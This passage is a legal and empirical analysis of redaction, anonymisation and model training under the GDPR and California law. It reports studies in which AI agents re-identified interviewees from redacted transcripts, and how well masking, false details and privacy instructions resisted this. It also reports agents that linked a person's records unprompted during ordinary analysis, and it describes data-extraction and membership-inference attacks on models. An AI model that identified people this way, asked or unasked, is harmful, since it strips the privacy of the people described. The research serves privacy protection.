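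Professors were much easier to identify than actors. On average, the configurations confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, field and publications are all indexed online and together fit only one person, while an actor shares credits with the rest of the cast. But the actors' interviews also contained fewer of the facts from their web pages, so the way the model wrote the interviews may explain part of the difference.

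### Masking, false details and privacy instructions

Wen and Li then tried four ways to protect 143 of the transcripts. First, they ran Presidio on text from which they had already removed the direct identifiers, so mainly places, organisations and similar names were left to mask. Second, they also paraphrased the masked text. Third, they replaced details about the subject with false but plausible ones, which extends surrogate substitution to indirect identifiers. Fourth, they left the transcripts unchanged and instructed the attacking models not to identify anyone.

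| Protection | Average share identified, 12 configurations | Most successful configuration |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original redaction | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Masking named entities | 62.0% | 85.3% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| False details | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| Privacy instruction to the attacking model | 21.6% | 58.0% |

After masking, at least one configuration still identified the subjects of 85.3% of the transcripts, and Kimi K3 alone reached that figure. Masking changed only 0.42% of the characters. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases that contain few names, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years.

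Wen and Li drew the 143 transcripts from the 506 interviews, out of 822, in which at least one configuration had already identified the person, so the 85.3% does not apply to interviews in general. The sample also seems to favour transcripts that are easy to identify. The strongest configuration had identified about 397 people, or 78% of the 506, yet three configurations identified 97.2% of the people in the sample. Masking would therefore probably protect a larger share of identifiable transcripts than this test suggests.

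False details protected subjects better than masking, but at least one configuration still identified 99 of the 143 subjects. Some models treated a contradictory detail as a transcription error and gave the right name anyway. False details also make a text less useful to anyone who needs the facts, and they could lead an attacker to the wrong person. In the main experiment, models sometimes failed to pick the subject's name even when it was in their search results, and in 81.6% of those cases they named a specific, uninvolved person.

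The privacy instruction had the largest average effect, but the effect varied widely. Two of the strongest configurations fell from about 95% to zero, while one version of GPT-5 Mini fell only from 61.5% to 58.0%. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name, the correct name had already appeared in its search results. A company could usefully give such an instruction to an agent that its own analysts use, but not to an agent used by a stranger who downloads the file.

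Masking also protected real transcripts poorly. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) collected 53 of Anthropic's interviews that an agent had linked to a person or a small group. After Presidio had masked them, three attacking models still identified between 26 and 40 of the 53, but rewriting methods designed to resist such agents left far fewer identifiable.

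### Why the success rates differ so much

Five of these studies used Anthropic's interviews. Ko's team also ran its agent on the scientists and confirmed six matches, which may overlap with Li's. The five studies' headline results look very different, but they are more similar when divided by the same kind of total.

| Study | Interviews tried | Matches | Share of the group they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
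| Li | 24 selected from 125 scientists | 6 | 4.8% |
| Ko and colleagues | Scientists only (125 in all) | 6 | 4.8% |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 selected from 125 scientists | 9 | 7.2% |
| Wen and Li | All 1,250 | 43 | 3.4% |
| Li and colleagues | All 1,250 | 53 | 4.2% |

Li chose the 24 scientists because they had mentioned published work, so identifying six of them does not mean that a quarter of all scientists are identifiable. The last two figures differ partly because the count of 53 includes interviews that an agent had narrowed down only to a small group, such as one paper's authors.

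The gap between 3.4% and the 48% in AgentDoxx has several likely causes. Every synthetic interview described someone with web pages about their work, and more than half of the subjects were journalists, filmmakers, company heads, professors or actors. Most of the real interviewees came from the general workforce, and many may have little about them online. Wen and Li also used a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, for most of the work on the real interviews and accepted a match only when repeated attempts produced the same name. The 3.4% could therefore be too low, though it could also be too high, since nobody has confirmed the 43 identities.

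High precision in a test may not carry over to ordinary files. Suppose an agent correctly names 60% of the people who can be found online and gives a wrong name for 1% of everyone it is asked about. If all 10,000 writers in a file can be found online, it gives 6,000 right names and 100 wrong ones, a precision of 98%. If only 100 of them can be found, it gives 60 right names and 100 wrong ones, and precision falls to 38%.

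Something like this may have happened with the real interviews. In Wen and Li's first attempts, the agent confidently named someone for 72 of them, but only 42 of those names held up in the repeated runs. An attacker can compensate by accepting only the surest matches. When Lermen's team simulated a search in which only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart, their system could keep 90% of its matches correct and still find at least 9% of the people who could be matched.

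All these figures describe what happens when someone tells an agent to identify people. They do not show how often anyone does so.

### Does a 3.4% success rate make a dataset personal data?

Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a technique that identifies just one person can count as successful, however many others it misses. If the 43 matches are correct, the 1,250 interviews as a whole contain personal data unless the holder treats the identifiable ones separately. A single correct match, or 0.08%, would have the same effect.

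The 3.4% chance of identification is an average across people in very different positions, so although it is small, it does not establish that the likelihood of identification is insignificant, as the law requires. If an attacker guesses a name for each interview, gets 43 right and cannot tell which, the result resembles the EDPB's example of the correctly guessed salary, which does not count as identification. If the attacker instead finds strong evidence for 43 people and nothing on the others, the likelihood is close to 100% for those 43, however many other interviews the file contains. The experiments mostly resemble the second case, because the agents cite matching publications and web pages and can indicate which of their answers are high-confidence.

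The EDPB requires a result reliable enough, in the circumstances, for someone to distinguish the person and treat them differently, but it does not say how sure an attacker must be. An advertiser might act on a match that is 80% likely to be right, since a mistake would do little harm, while a newspaper would need much more certainty before printing a name. A precision of 89% to 97% would probably be enough for many purposes. A holder could still dispute particular matches, including those for Anthropic's interviews, where the identities are unconfirmed, though the argument is weak where a dissertation matches an interview in detail.

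The means of identification must also be reasonably likely to be used, and cost would do little to deter their use. Each attempt costs less than $0.50, so trying all 1,250 interviews once would cost under $625, or about $15 for each of the 43 matches. It would also be difficult to argue that a four-minute web search takes disproportionate effort.

People can also be identified when no one intends it. Ko's team gave agents two tables of ten records each, with exactly one person in common, and asked for an ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 matched the person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases and GPT-5 in up to 25%. This was far easier than searching the web, but it supports the EDPB's warning that people may identify someone by accident, as a university researcher could when using an agent to study complaints.

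When Li reported the six matches, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Consent can make publishing personal data lawful, but it does not make the data anonymous. A parcel company could not give the same answer, because most customers who write to a help desk have not agreed to publication.

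Removing the 43 identifiable interviews would reduce the risk but would not show that the other 1,207 are anonymous. By another count, 53 were identifiable, and stronger models or newly published papers may expose more. Identifying someone is good evidence that a record is personal data, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that it is anonymous, because it shows only what one agent could find at one time. In California, the identifiable interviews would probably not stop the others from qualifying as deidentified.

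The share of identifiable tickets in the parcel company's archive could be far lower than 3.4%, which would be 340 out of 10,000. The interviews asked people at length about their work, while most customers write only a few lines about a late delivery. But at least Marta's ticket would still be identifiable, because an agent could trace it to her by searching for the music school's staff page.

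## What duties apply to the redaction itself?

Redacting personal data is a form of processing, so both laws apply to that step even when the result falls outside them. The parcel company's software has to read Marta's name, account number and mention of her inhaler before it can remove them. Under the GDPR, the company needs a legal basis for redacting her complaint and must tell customers about the redaction and keep records. California's rules mainly limit how much information the company uses, and they may require a written risk assessment before the redaction starts.

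### A legal basis for removing data

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. A help desk usually relies on its contract with the customer or on its legitimate interests. In its draft anonymisation guidelines, the EDPB presumes that anonymising data has the same legal basis as the processing that preceded it, if the anonymisation is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

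If the company removes the personal details from each complaint as soon as it is resolved, so that it can close the case without keeping them, the redaction is part of handling complaints and has the same legal basis. But if the company redacts a year's complaints to study why parcels go missing, the purpose has changed and the presumption no longer applies. The company must then show that the study is compatible with the reason it collected the complaints, or find a separate legal basis. Under Article 6(4), safeguards such as pseudonymisation count in favour of compatibility, so good redaction makes the study easier to justify.

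The EDPB's presumption covers anonymisation. It probably also covers masking that falls short of anonymity, since the reasoning is the same. A copy masked this way is still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for everything it later does with that copy.

Many companies would choose legitimate interests for such a study. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a consultation draft, set out the three conditions. The controller or a third party must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence. Finding out why parcels disappear is clearly a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show if the analysts could learn the same thing from one-sentence summaries.

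Redaction helps most with the third condition, the balancing test. The EDPB treats immediate anonymisation, followed by immediate deletion of the originals, as a factor in the controller's favour because it limits the effect on people. This factor could count only partly in the parcel company's favour, because the company masks only names and account numbers and keeps the originals.

### The exemption for health and other sensitive data

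Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership, unless an exemption applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exemptions. "My asthma inhaler was in the parcel you lost" is health data, so the company needs an exemption to process that sentence, even just to delete it.

The exemptions include explicit consent, the handling of legal claims, health care, and research or statistics with a basis in law. Marta's complaint might count as a legal claim because she demands compensation, and the EDPB's presumption would then extend the exemption to redaction done in handling it. A later study of lost parcels would be harder to exempt. A hospital can usually rely on the exemptions more easily, since the health care exemption covers its notes and the research exemption may cover a redacted copy.

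A large batch makes this worse. The EDPB cites the Court's ruling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* that a mixture of sensitive and ordinary data counts as sensitive whenever the holder cannot process the parts separately. The company doesn't know which of its 10,000 tickets mention an illness until its software has scanned them, so on a strict reading the whole unredacted batch needs an exemption. Redacting each ticket while handling the complaint, before any study begins, would probably be safer.

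The Digital Omnibus, which is not yet law, may relax these rules. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains that the Commission proposed a legitimate-interest basis for developing and operating AI, and an exemption for sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training. The exemption could help a company that trains its own redaction model on real complaints, but it is less clear whether it would help one that only runs a finished model. White reports that the Council's position also allows some use of sensitive data to train AI, with new safeguards.

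### What to tell customers

The company's privacy notice has to cover the redaction. The EDPB wants controllers to state clearly that they will process personal data to produce anonymous data, which then falls outside the GDPR. They should not use words such as "anonymous", "de-identified" or "de-personalised" if people are still identifiable.

Many notices that promise to "anonymise your messages" would fail this standard, because the software only masks direct identifiers. The parcel company could instead write: "We remove names and account numbers from your messages before we study them. Other details may still identify you." If the company uses an outside redaction service, the notice also has to mention that recipient, at least by category.

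A company that serves both Europe and California has to word its notice carefully, because the public commitment that California requires for deidentified information could mislead European customers if the same file is still personal data in the EU. The company could put the commitment in a section for California residents and specify which datasets it covers.

### Impact assessments and records

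Under Article 35, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people, particularly if it uses new technology. The article lists large-scale processing of special-category data as one such case. A hospital that plans to run a million clinical notes through a language model would almost certainly need an assessment, even though the aim is to protect patients. A two-person courier firm that masks phone numbers probably would not. The parcel company falls between the two, and whether it needs an assessment depends largely on how many customers mention their health.

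The assessment describes the processing, examines whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. For redaction, the risks include a tool missing personal details, and missing them more often for some groups than for others. If a tool often misses Ukrainian surnames and the company has many Ukrainian customers, the assessment should address that before the project starts.

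The EDPB says controllers should also document the anonymisation process, including their tests of the results, and keep these records after the process ends. For a redaction tool, useful records would include the version, the settings, the labels it used, the size of each test sample and the number of misses. A log that stores the text of every detected detail gathers customers' names and account numbers in one place, so it needs at least as much protection as the tickets. The company can usually log only counts and positions instead.

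The company may also need to reopen the assessment after a security incident, because stolen originals could make people in the redacted file identifiable again. The EDPB expects the organisation that suffered the incident to determine its role and whether it must notify the authority and the people affected.

### How redaction helps even when it falls short

A masked ticket that still identifies Marta exposes less about her than the original, and this counts in the company's favor under the GDPR in several ways.

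The GDPR's data minimisation principle limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. In its draft on web scraping, the EDPB lists measures a developer could take after collecting data, including pattern-matching filters, replacing real data with synthetic data, and pseudonymisation. These measures can count towards minimisation without making the data anonymous. The draft concerns training data, but the principle applies equally to a help desk, where even a simple rule that removes account numbers would reduce the personal data analysts see.

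Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design, so a controller must build suitable safeguards into its systems when it plans them and when it runs them. The article names pseudonymisation as an example. By default, the systems should also process only the data that each purpose needs. A company that masks tickets before its search engine indexes them satisfies this better than one that stores everything and redacts only when someone asks for a copy.

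Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk and mentions pseudonymisation and encryption. Redaction helps because a thief who steals the masked tickets gets no account numbers. The article also calls for regular tests of whether security measures work, so a company that never checks its redaction tool is in a weak position to cite it as a security measure.

The GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data, and the EDPB notes that anonymising a copy without deleting the original does not help meet that limit. If the parcel company should have erased Marta's message after two years, having a masked version does not justify keeping the original.

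### Necessary and proportionate in California

California has no list of legal bases. Under section 7002 of the California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, a business may collect, use, keep and share personal information if doing so is reasonably necessary and proportionate to a purpose consumers would reasonably expect, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. It needs consent for any other purpose.

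Customers who complain about lost parcels expect the company to look for the parcels. Studying why parcels go missing is a different purpose, but probably a compatible one. In the regulations' examples, using information to repair errors in a service the consumer requested has a strong link to what the consumer expected, while the link between cloud storage and research on an unrelated facial recognition service is weak.

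The business then has to consider the minimum information it needs, the possible harm to consumers, and any additional safeguards. Redaction matters most to the first. If analysts can find the failing depots without customers' names, the names are not part of the minimum, and giving the analysts full tickets is hard to defend. Redaction could also serve as a safeguard, though the regulations' examples are encryption and automatic deletion.

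### Does a redaction project need a risk assessment?

According to CalPrivacy's *7 Things to Know Before 2026 CCPA Updates Take Effect*, businesses have had to complete a risk assessment since January 1, 2026, before starting activities such as selling or sharing personal information, processing sensitive personal information, or using automated technology for significant decisions.

A redaction project is more likely to need an assessment because of what its text contains than because of the redaction itself, which is not on the list of activities that require one. Masking a name is not a significant decision, a term that covers matters such as loans, housing, jobs and health care. Training a redaction model would not normally trigger an assessment either, because the rule on training covers technology for significant decisions, identity verification, facial or emotion recognition, and physical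 or biological profiling.

The regulations set no minimum amount of sensitive information for this purpose. Information that reveals someone's immigration status is sensitive, so one customer who writes "my green card was in the envelope you lost" may be enough. Health information counts only if the business has "collected and analyzed" it concerning a consumer's health. A help desk that only receives a remark about an inhaler might not meet that description, but one that uses a tool to search messages for medical terms and mask them arguably does. The contents of an email are also sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, as the parcel company is for Marta's complaint. That exception does not cover an email provider that redacts its users' private messages.

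Any large help desk should probably assume it needs an assessment. One assessment can cover similar activities with similar risks, so the redaction may fit within an assessment of how the company handles complaints. The company can also reuse a GDPR impact assessment if it adds anything California requires that the GDPR assessment lacks.

The business must state the purpose specifically in the report. "To improve our services" is too vague, but "to find out which depots lose the most parcels" would probably do. The report also covers the minimum information needed, how long the business will keep it, roughly how many consumers are involved, which vendors receive the information, and the planned safeguards. The business must also identify the benefits of the processing and the harms to consumers' privacy in the assessment, but it does not have to include them in the report. The goal is to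 restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits, so a business that finds this imbalance should do more than file the report.

The business has until December 31, 2027 to finish the assessment for an activity that began before 2026 and continues. It must review each assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change, which could include switching from a local tool to an outside provider. By April 1, 2028, it must send the agency summary information about its assessments from 2026 and 2027. The agency or the Attorney General can demand the full reports at any time, and the business then has 30 days to provide them.

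### Cybersecurity audits

The audit requirement depends on a business's revenue and its handling of personal information, so starting a redaction project does not trigger it. A business needs an annual audit if it earns half or more of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if it exceeds the CCPA's revenue threshold and, in the preceding year, processed the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or the sensitive information of at least 50,000 consumers. Redaction is unlikely to bring a business below these processing thresholds, because it must process the original messages to redact them.

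The first reports are due on April 1, 2028 for businesses with revenue above $100 million in 2026. The deadline is April 1, 2029 for businesses with revenue from $50 million to $100 million, and April 1, 2030 for those below $50 million.

The audit covers redaction because the auditor must assess, where applicable, whether the company's applications mask certain sensitive information by default, along with other personal information as appropriate. The regulations define masking as systematically removing details or replacing them with symbols such as asterisks. The cross-reference for the sensitive information seems to contain a misprint, but it evidently refers to items such as social security numbers and account log-ins. A help-desk screen that shows only the last digits of a bank card number is an obvious example of masking, and a tool that removes such numbers from free text should count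 too.

Auditors may work for the company if they are independent of what they assess, but they cannot rely mainly on management's assurances. They need evidence such as documents, samples and tests. So a vendor's claim that its tool finds 98% of personal details would not be enough by itself.

### Redacting in-house or through a provider

The parcel company could run a small model on its own computers or send each ticket to a language model hosted by another company. The hosted model might redact better, but its provider would receive Marta's name, her account number and the mention of her asthma unredacted.

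If the company runs the model on computers it controls, no vendor sees the tickets and the company needs no vendor contract. If it rents servers from a cloud provider, that provider is normally a processor, even if the redaction model is free and open.

When a hosted model does the redaction, its provider becomes a processor under the GDPR and, if the contract includes the terms the law requires, a service provider under the CCPA. The GDPR also prescribes terms for the contract.

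| Subject | GDPR, Article 28 | CCPA regulations, section 7051 |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | The vendor acts only on documented instructions | The contract names a specific business purpose and prohibits selling or sharing the information |
| **Subcontractors** | The company must authorise them, and the same duties bind them | They need a contract with the same required terms |
| **Checks** | The vendor supplies evidence of compliance and allows audits | The company may take reasonable steps, such as scans or yearly tests |
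| **Customers' requests** | The vendor helps the company respond | The vendor enables the company to comply, or complies when told of a request |
| **End of the service** | The vendor deletes or returns the data, unless the law requires storage | The vendor may keep information only for permitted purposes |

The provider's status depends more on the contract in California than under the GDPR. In California, a provider without a contract that meets the requirements is not a service provider, and the company's disclosure of tickets to it may count as a sale. Customers would then have a right to opt out, and the sale alone would require a risk assessment. Under the GDPR, a provider that acts on the company's instructions remains a processor even without a contract, but both parties are then in breach of Article 28.

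Customers' expectations also matter in California. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency, consumers expect an online shop to give their address to a delivery firm, because that firm's role is apparent, but they may not expect a disclosure to a vendor whose role they cannot see. An AI company that receives complaints about lost parcels is such a vendor, so the parcel company has reason to disclose the arrangement prominently.

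**Retention.** If the provider keeps every request for 30 days, it holds a month of unredacted tickets. If Marta asks the company to erase her message, the company has to make sure that the provider deletes its copy too. A company that chooses a hosted model should therefore ask for the shortest possible retention period, or none.

The two laws differ on whether the provider may use those tickets to improve its own product. In California, a service provider may use personal information internally to build or improve the services it supplies to the business, even if the contract doesn't mention this. It may not use the information to perform services for someone else. The regulations give the example of an email marketing firm, which may study how one client's customers respond and then offer the improved service to everyone. A redaction vendor could presumably study the personal data it missed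 in the same way. Under the GDPR, a provider that does this for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis, plus an exemption to use the information about Marta's asthma. The company also needs a legal basis for sharing the data for that purpose.

**International transfers** matter only under the GDPR. If the provider is outside the European Economic Area, the company needs a recognised ground for the transfer. This can be a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses plus a check that local law does not undermine them. The company may still need a ground when the data centre is in Europe, if the provider's engineers can open the tickets from elsewhere. Running the model on the company's own computers in the EU involves no such transfer.

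As a compromise, the parcel company can mask the tickets locally and send only the masked text to the hosted model for rewriting. This greatly reduces what a leak at the provider could expose, but the company still needs a contract with the provider, and the transfer rules still apply. Under the EDPB's draft, a masked ticket that the company can trace to Marta is also personal data for a provider working on the company's behalf.

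### Who answers for a vendor's misses?

If the provider returns Marta's ticket with "Keller" still in it and the company publishes the file, the company is accountable for the publication under the GDPR because it is the controller. The provider has its own duties, including security, record-keeping and reporting breaches to the company, but a missed surname does not necessarily violate any of them. A tool with 98% recall is expected to miss 2% of details. The company must also use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, so it should have checked the tool's performance before signing.

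The CCPA gives a business some protection if a service provider misuses information and the business had no reason to expect it. The California Privacy Protection Agency warns that a business that never enforces its contract or tests the vendor's systems might lose this defence. The defence would not obviously help with Marta's surname, because the company published it and the vendor did not misuse it.

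A company that wants compensation for personal data the tool misses therefore has to negotiate it. The contract could set a minimum recall on the company's own tickets, allow regular testing, and state who pays if the tool falls short. A company that runs a free model such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter on its own computers has no vendor to negotiate with. It would also find it hard to argue that it relied on a promise, because OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymisation.

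## Does redacting training data take a language model outside these laws?

Redacting the training data takes a language model outside the GDPR only if nobody could realistically extract personal data from the model about the people in its training data. Redaction makes this more likely, but European regulators usually expect the developer to test the model too. Under California law, personal information can exist in an AI system that can output it, so consumers may also have rights over the system.

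### How a model comes to repeat a customer's details

A language model learns by predicting the next token in its training text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Mostly it picks up general patterns, such as how complaints tend to begin, but it can also memorise particular passages. If the parcel company trained a model on Marta's original message, the model might complete the prompt "This is Marta Keller, account" with "4471 9020".

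The CNIL, the French data protection authority, says in its guide *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) that memorisation is more likely when the training data contains precise identifying details, and when the model has many parameters relative to the amount of training data. Models also tend to memorise rare and repeated data first.

A model cannot learn an account number from a ticket if the software removed the number before training, but it can still learn details that the software missed. If 10,000 tickets contain three direct identifiers each, a tool with 98% recall leaves 600 of them in the text. The model would probably memorise only some of these, but redaction tools tend to miss unusual names, and models tend to memorise unusual data first. A missed surname may also recur in all of a customer's messages and in replies that quote them. Removing duplicates,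 as the CNIL recommends, therefore complements redaction.

Masking also leaves indirect identifiers in place. A model that has memorised "I teach cello at the only music school in Brisk Harbour" could repeat the sentence to someone who then looks up the school.

A model can also reveal who was in its training data without repeating any of it. In one of the CNIL's examples, a developer trains a model on households' electricity records to recognise domestic appliances. If only a few of those households own a particular appliance, the model may detect it with noticeably higher confidence in their records than in the records of owners outside the training data. An attacker could use the difference to work out which households' records were used for training. Removing names from the records would not prevent this kind of attack, which is called membership inference.

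### When a model counts as anonymous

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered that it does not, and that authorities must decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and it still counts as personal data despite its mathematical form if someone can extract it. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

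For other models, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model;
- that someone obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

The assessor considers all the means reasonably likely to be used, as with a redacted text. Both likelihoods must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so the whole model may remain under the GDPR if someone can extract even one customer's details.

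A filter that blocks account numbers in the model's answers reduces only the likelihood of obtaining data through queries. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the filter. A developer who publishes a model for download therefore has to show more than a developer whose model only a few employees can use. The EDPB accepts that authorities may expect different levels of testing in the two cases.

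### What evidence a developer needs

According to the EDPB, authorities should examine how the developer chose its sources and prepared the data. They should ask whether the developer considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data, its reasons if it decided not to, and what filters it applied before training. A record of the redaction tool's settings and test results would help answer these questions.

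Authorities should also examine the training method. The EDPB gives particular weight to privacy-preserving techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that including Marta's ticket changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε protects her more. If ε is 0.1, the limit is about 1.11. The guarantee also covers details that the redaction tool missed. But if it applies to single tickets and Marta wrote 40 of them, the limit for all her tickets together is *e*⁴, or about 55. Adding more noise increases protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

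The developer should then attack its own model, for instance by trying to make it repeat training text. The EDPB warns that withstanding a known attack shows only that the model resists that attack. The developer should record who ran the tests, when and how they ran them, and the results, and should keep any impact assessment or advice from a data protection officer. If the records do not confirm that the developer took effective measures, the authority can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability duty.

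The CNIL requires developers to analyse whether the GDPR applies to a model whenever its training data contains personal data. Masked tickets usually still contain some, so masking does not remove the need for the analysis. In most cases the developer also has to run attack tests, and the CNIL recommends starting with the easiest. If an attack succeeds, the developer can stop and assume that every type of data in the training set is equally easy to extract, or continue with harder attacks to find out which data is really at risk.

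In the CNIL's example, a hospital trains a model on public web text and then fine-tunes it on pseudonymised medical reports, so that it can help write new ones. Simple prompts make the model output personal data from the web text. If the hospital does no further testing, it has to treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract. More tests might show that the reports are much harder to extract, which would affect the safeguards the hospital needs.

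If personal data can be extracted from a model, its developer can still build a system around it that prevents extraction, for example by filtering outputs and blocking users' direct access to the model. If attack tests on the whole system show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, using the system may fall outside the GDPR, although the model itself remains covered.

If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the developer may have to report a data breach. The CNIL says the developer is not necessarily at fault, and may escape liability if it had documented a sufficient analysis, could not have foreseen the new extraction technique, and responded properly.

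### Hamburg's argument that models store no personal data

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, one of Germany's regional authorities, reached a different conclusion five months before the EDPB's opinion. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one on a server does not count as processing personal data, and nobody can demand that the developer erase their data from it.

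Hamburg's main argument is about tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks text. The model splits "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and learns how likely each is to follow the others. It learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", which is a fact about German rather than about Mia Müller. Hamburg contrasts this with an IP address or a vehicle identification number, which is meant to point to a particular person or object.

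This argument is probably too broad, because it would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers that mean nothing individually. Hamburg rejects a similar comparison with encryption because a key restores an encrypted text completely, while nothing can restore a model's entire training data. But Marta's privacy depends on whether a prompt can return her account number, which doesn't require restoring the other tickets.

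Hamburg also argues that extraction takes disproportionate effort and may be illegal. Researchers in one experiment spent about $200 on 25 million queries, but Hamburg objects that this figure leaves out their expertise, their time and the work of comparing the outputs with nine terabytes of text. Without such a comparison, an attacker cannot easily tell a memorised detail from an invented one. This argument is reasonable for large general models but weaker for a model fine-tuned on a company's own tickets. The company can compare the outputs with the tickets, and a neighbour who knows Marta could recognise her without them. Hamburg accepts that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data.

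Other authorities have since moved away from Hamburg's position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), said that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. According to the CNIL (2025), the EDPB's opinion means that the GDPR often applies to models trained on personal data.

Redaction is worthwhile even on Hamburg's view, because training on personal data still needs a legal basis and people keep their rights over a system's inputs and outputs. Hamburg advises organisations to fine-tune on as little personal data as possible and to prefer synthetic data where it is suitable.

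### If the training was unlawful

Suppose the parcel company trains a model on complaints and has no legal basis for doing so. According to the EDPB, an authority can fine the company or order it to erase part of the training data. If partial erasure is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase all the data or the model itself, as long as this is proportionate. The authority may take into account whether retraining would solve the problem.

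If the model retains personal data, the effect of unlawful training on its later use depends on the circumstances. A company that relies on legitimate interests to keep using the model must count the unlawful training against itself in the balancing test. Another company must make appropriate checks before adopting the model, for example whether a court or an authority has found an infringement, or whether the training data came from a data breach. Hamburg's data protection authority would hold only the developer responsible for the training.

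If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to operating it, even if the training was unlawful. The data protection authority can still act against the training. National law may be stricter, and the EDPB points to a provision in Italy's data protection code that bars the use of unlawfully processed data.

### What the web-scraping guidelines expect of filters

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, whose consultation closed on 30 October 2026, are the most detailed European guidance on filtering text before training a model. They cover private organisations that scrape outside sources for generative AI or reuse scraped data. They exclude an organisation's own data, so they would not directly govern the parcel company's tickets, though many of the principles are the same.

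The EDPB wants developers to start filtering before collection by excluding unnecessary categories of data, such as bank transactions and location data, and avoiding sites used mainly by children. During collection, developers can remove phone numbers and similar details by their format. Afterwards, they can replace direct identifiers with placeholders and train on the result. In its draft, the EDPB also mentions removing duplicates to limit memorisation.

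When a developer weighs its interests against those of the people concerned, it cannot count measures that the GDPR already requires, including those needed for data minimisation, as additional safeguards. A basic filter for phone numbers may therefore be only the minimum the GDPR requires. In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB suggested replacing names and email addresses with fake ones as a possible additional safeguard, because training a language model often does not depend on the real ones.

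Sensitive data is harder to handle because even a careful developer will collect some by accident. The EDPB looks to *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, for guidance. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a link, but does not have to check every page in advance.

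The EDPB thinks this reasoning could cover AI training under four conditions. The scraping must resemble a search engine's activity in relevant ways, and the developer must collect the sensitive data only incidentally. It must be difficult or impossible to tell in advance what the data contains. Finally, the developer must take measures throughout the model's life, from filtering before collection to monitoring the model's outputs.

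The parcel company would struggle to meet the first condition because, unlike a search engine, it receives complaints directly from its customers and could check them before training.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the draft's admission that developers may not know what they have collected and that models cannot easily unlearn it, but argues that the EDPB has not always adjusted its requirements accordingly. For example, the draft expects developers to consider unlearning in the longer term, as techniques improve.

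### A legal place for imperfect filtering

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add an exemption to Article 9 of the GDPR for sensitive data that remains in datasets or models when developing and operating AI. A developer would first have to take appropriate measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data. If it still found some, it would have to remove the data. If removal took disproportionate effort, for instance because it required rebuilding the model, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

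| | EDPB's draft, under present law | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | Developers whose scraping resembles a search engine's activity | Anyone developing or operating an AI system or model |
| **Before training** | Precise criteria and filters | Appropriate measures to avoid sensitive data |
| **Sensitive data found in the dataset** | Delete it immediately or once identified | Remove it unless the effort is disproportionate |
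| **Sensitive data in the model** | Prevent extraction and filter outputs | Remove it or, if the effort is disproportionate, protect it from output and disclosure |

At present, a single sensitive detail can bring a whole batch of data under the ban if the company cannot separate it from the rest. Under the proposal, a missed detail would not by itself make the training unlawful, but the company would have to show that its filter was appropriate and that it dealt properly with any sensitive details it found later. Slaughter and May's *Caught in the web* (2026) suggests that the measures in the EDPB's draft could indicate what safeguards the new exemption would require.

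The exemption would not cover every company that filters its data. A company that used only OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has no label for illnesses, could hardly claim to have tried to avoid health data. It would need a second tool or a language model to look for such data. The exemption also does not cover a hospital that wants its model to learn about illnesses, because the hospital would be including health data on purpose. Names and account numbers are outside the exemption and need only an ordinary legal basis.

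One could object that the phrase "disproportionate effort" favours the developers who collected the most data. Removing a few health remarks from 10,000 tickets is manageable, but removing such remarks from a model trained on much of the web may be impossible. People would then depend on output filters, which can fail. The member states' October 2026 position keeps an exemption but, as White reports, adds safeguards. Even so, noyb objected to its AI provisions.

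### California's AB 1008 and deletion requests

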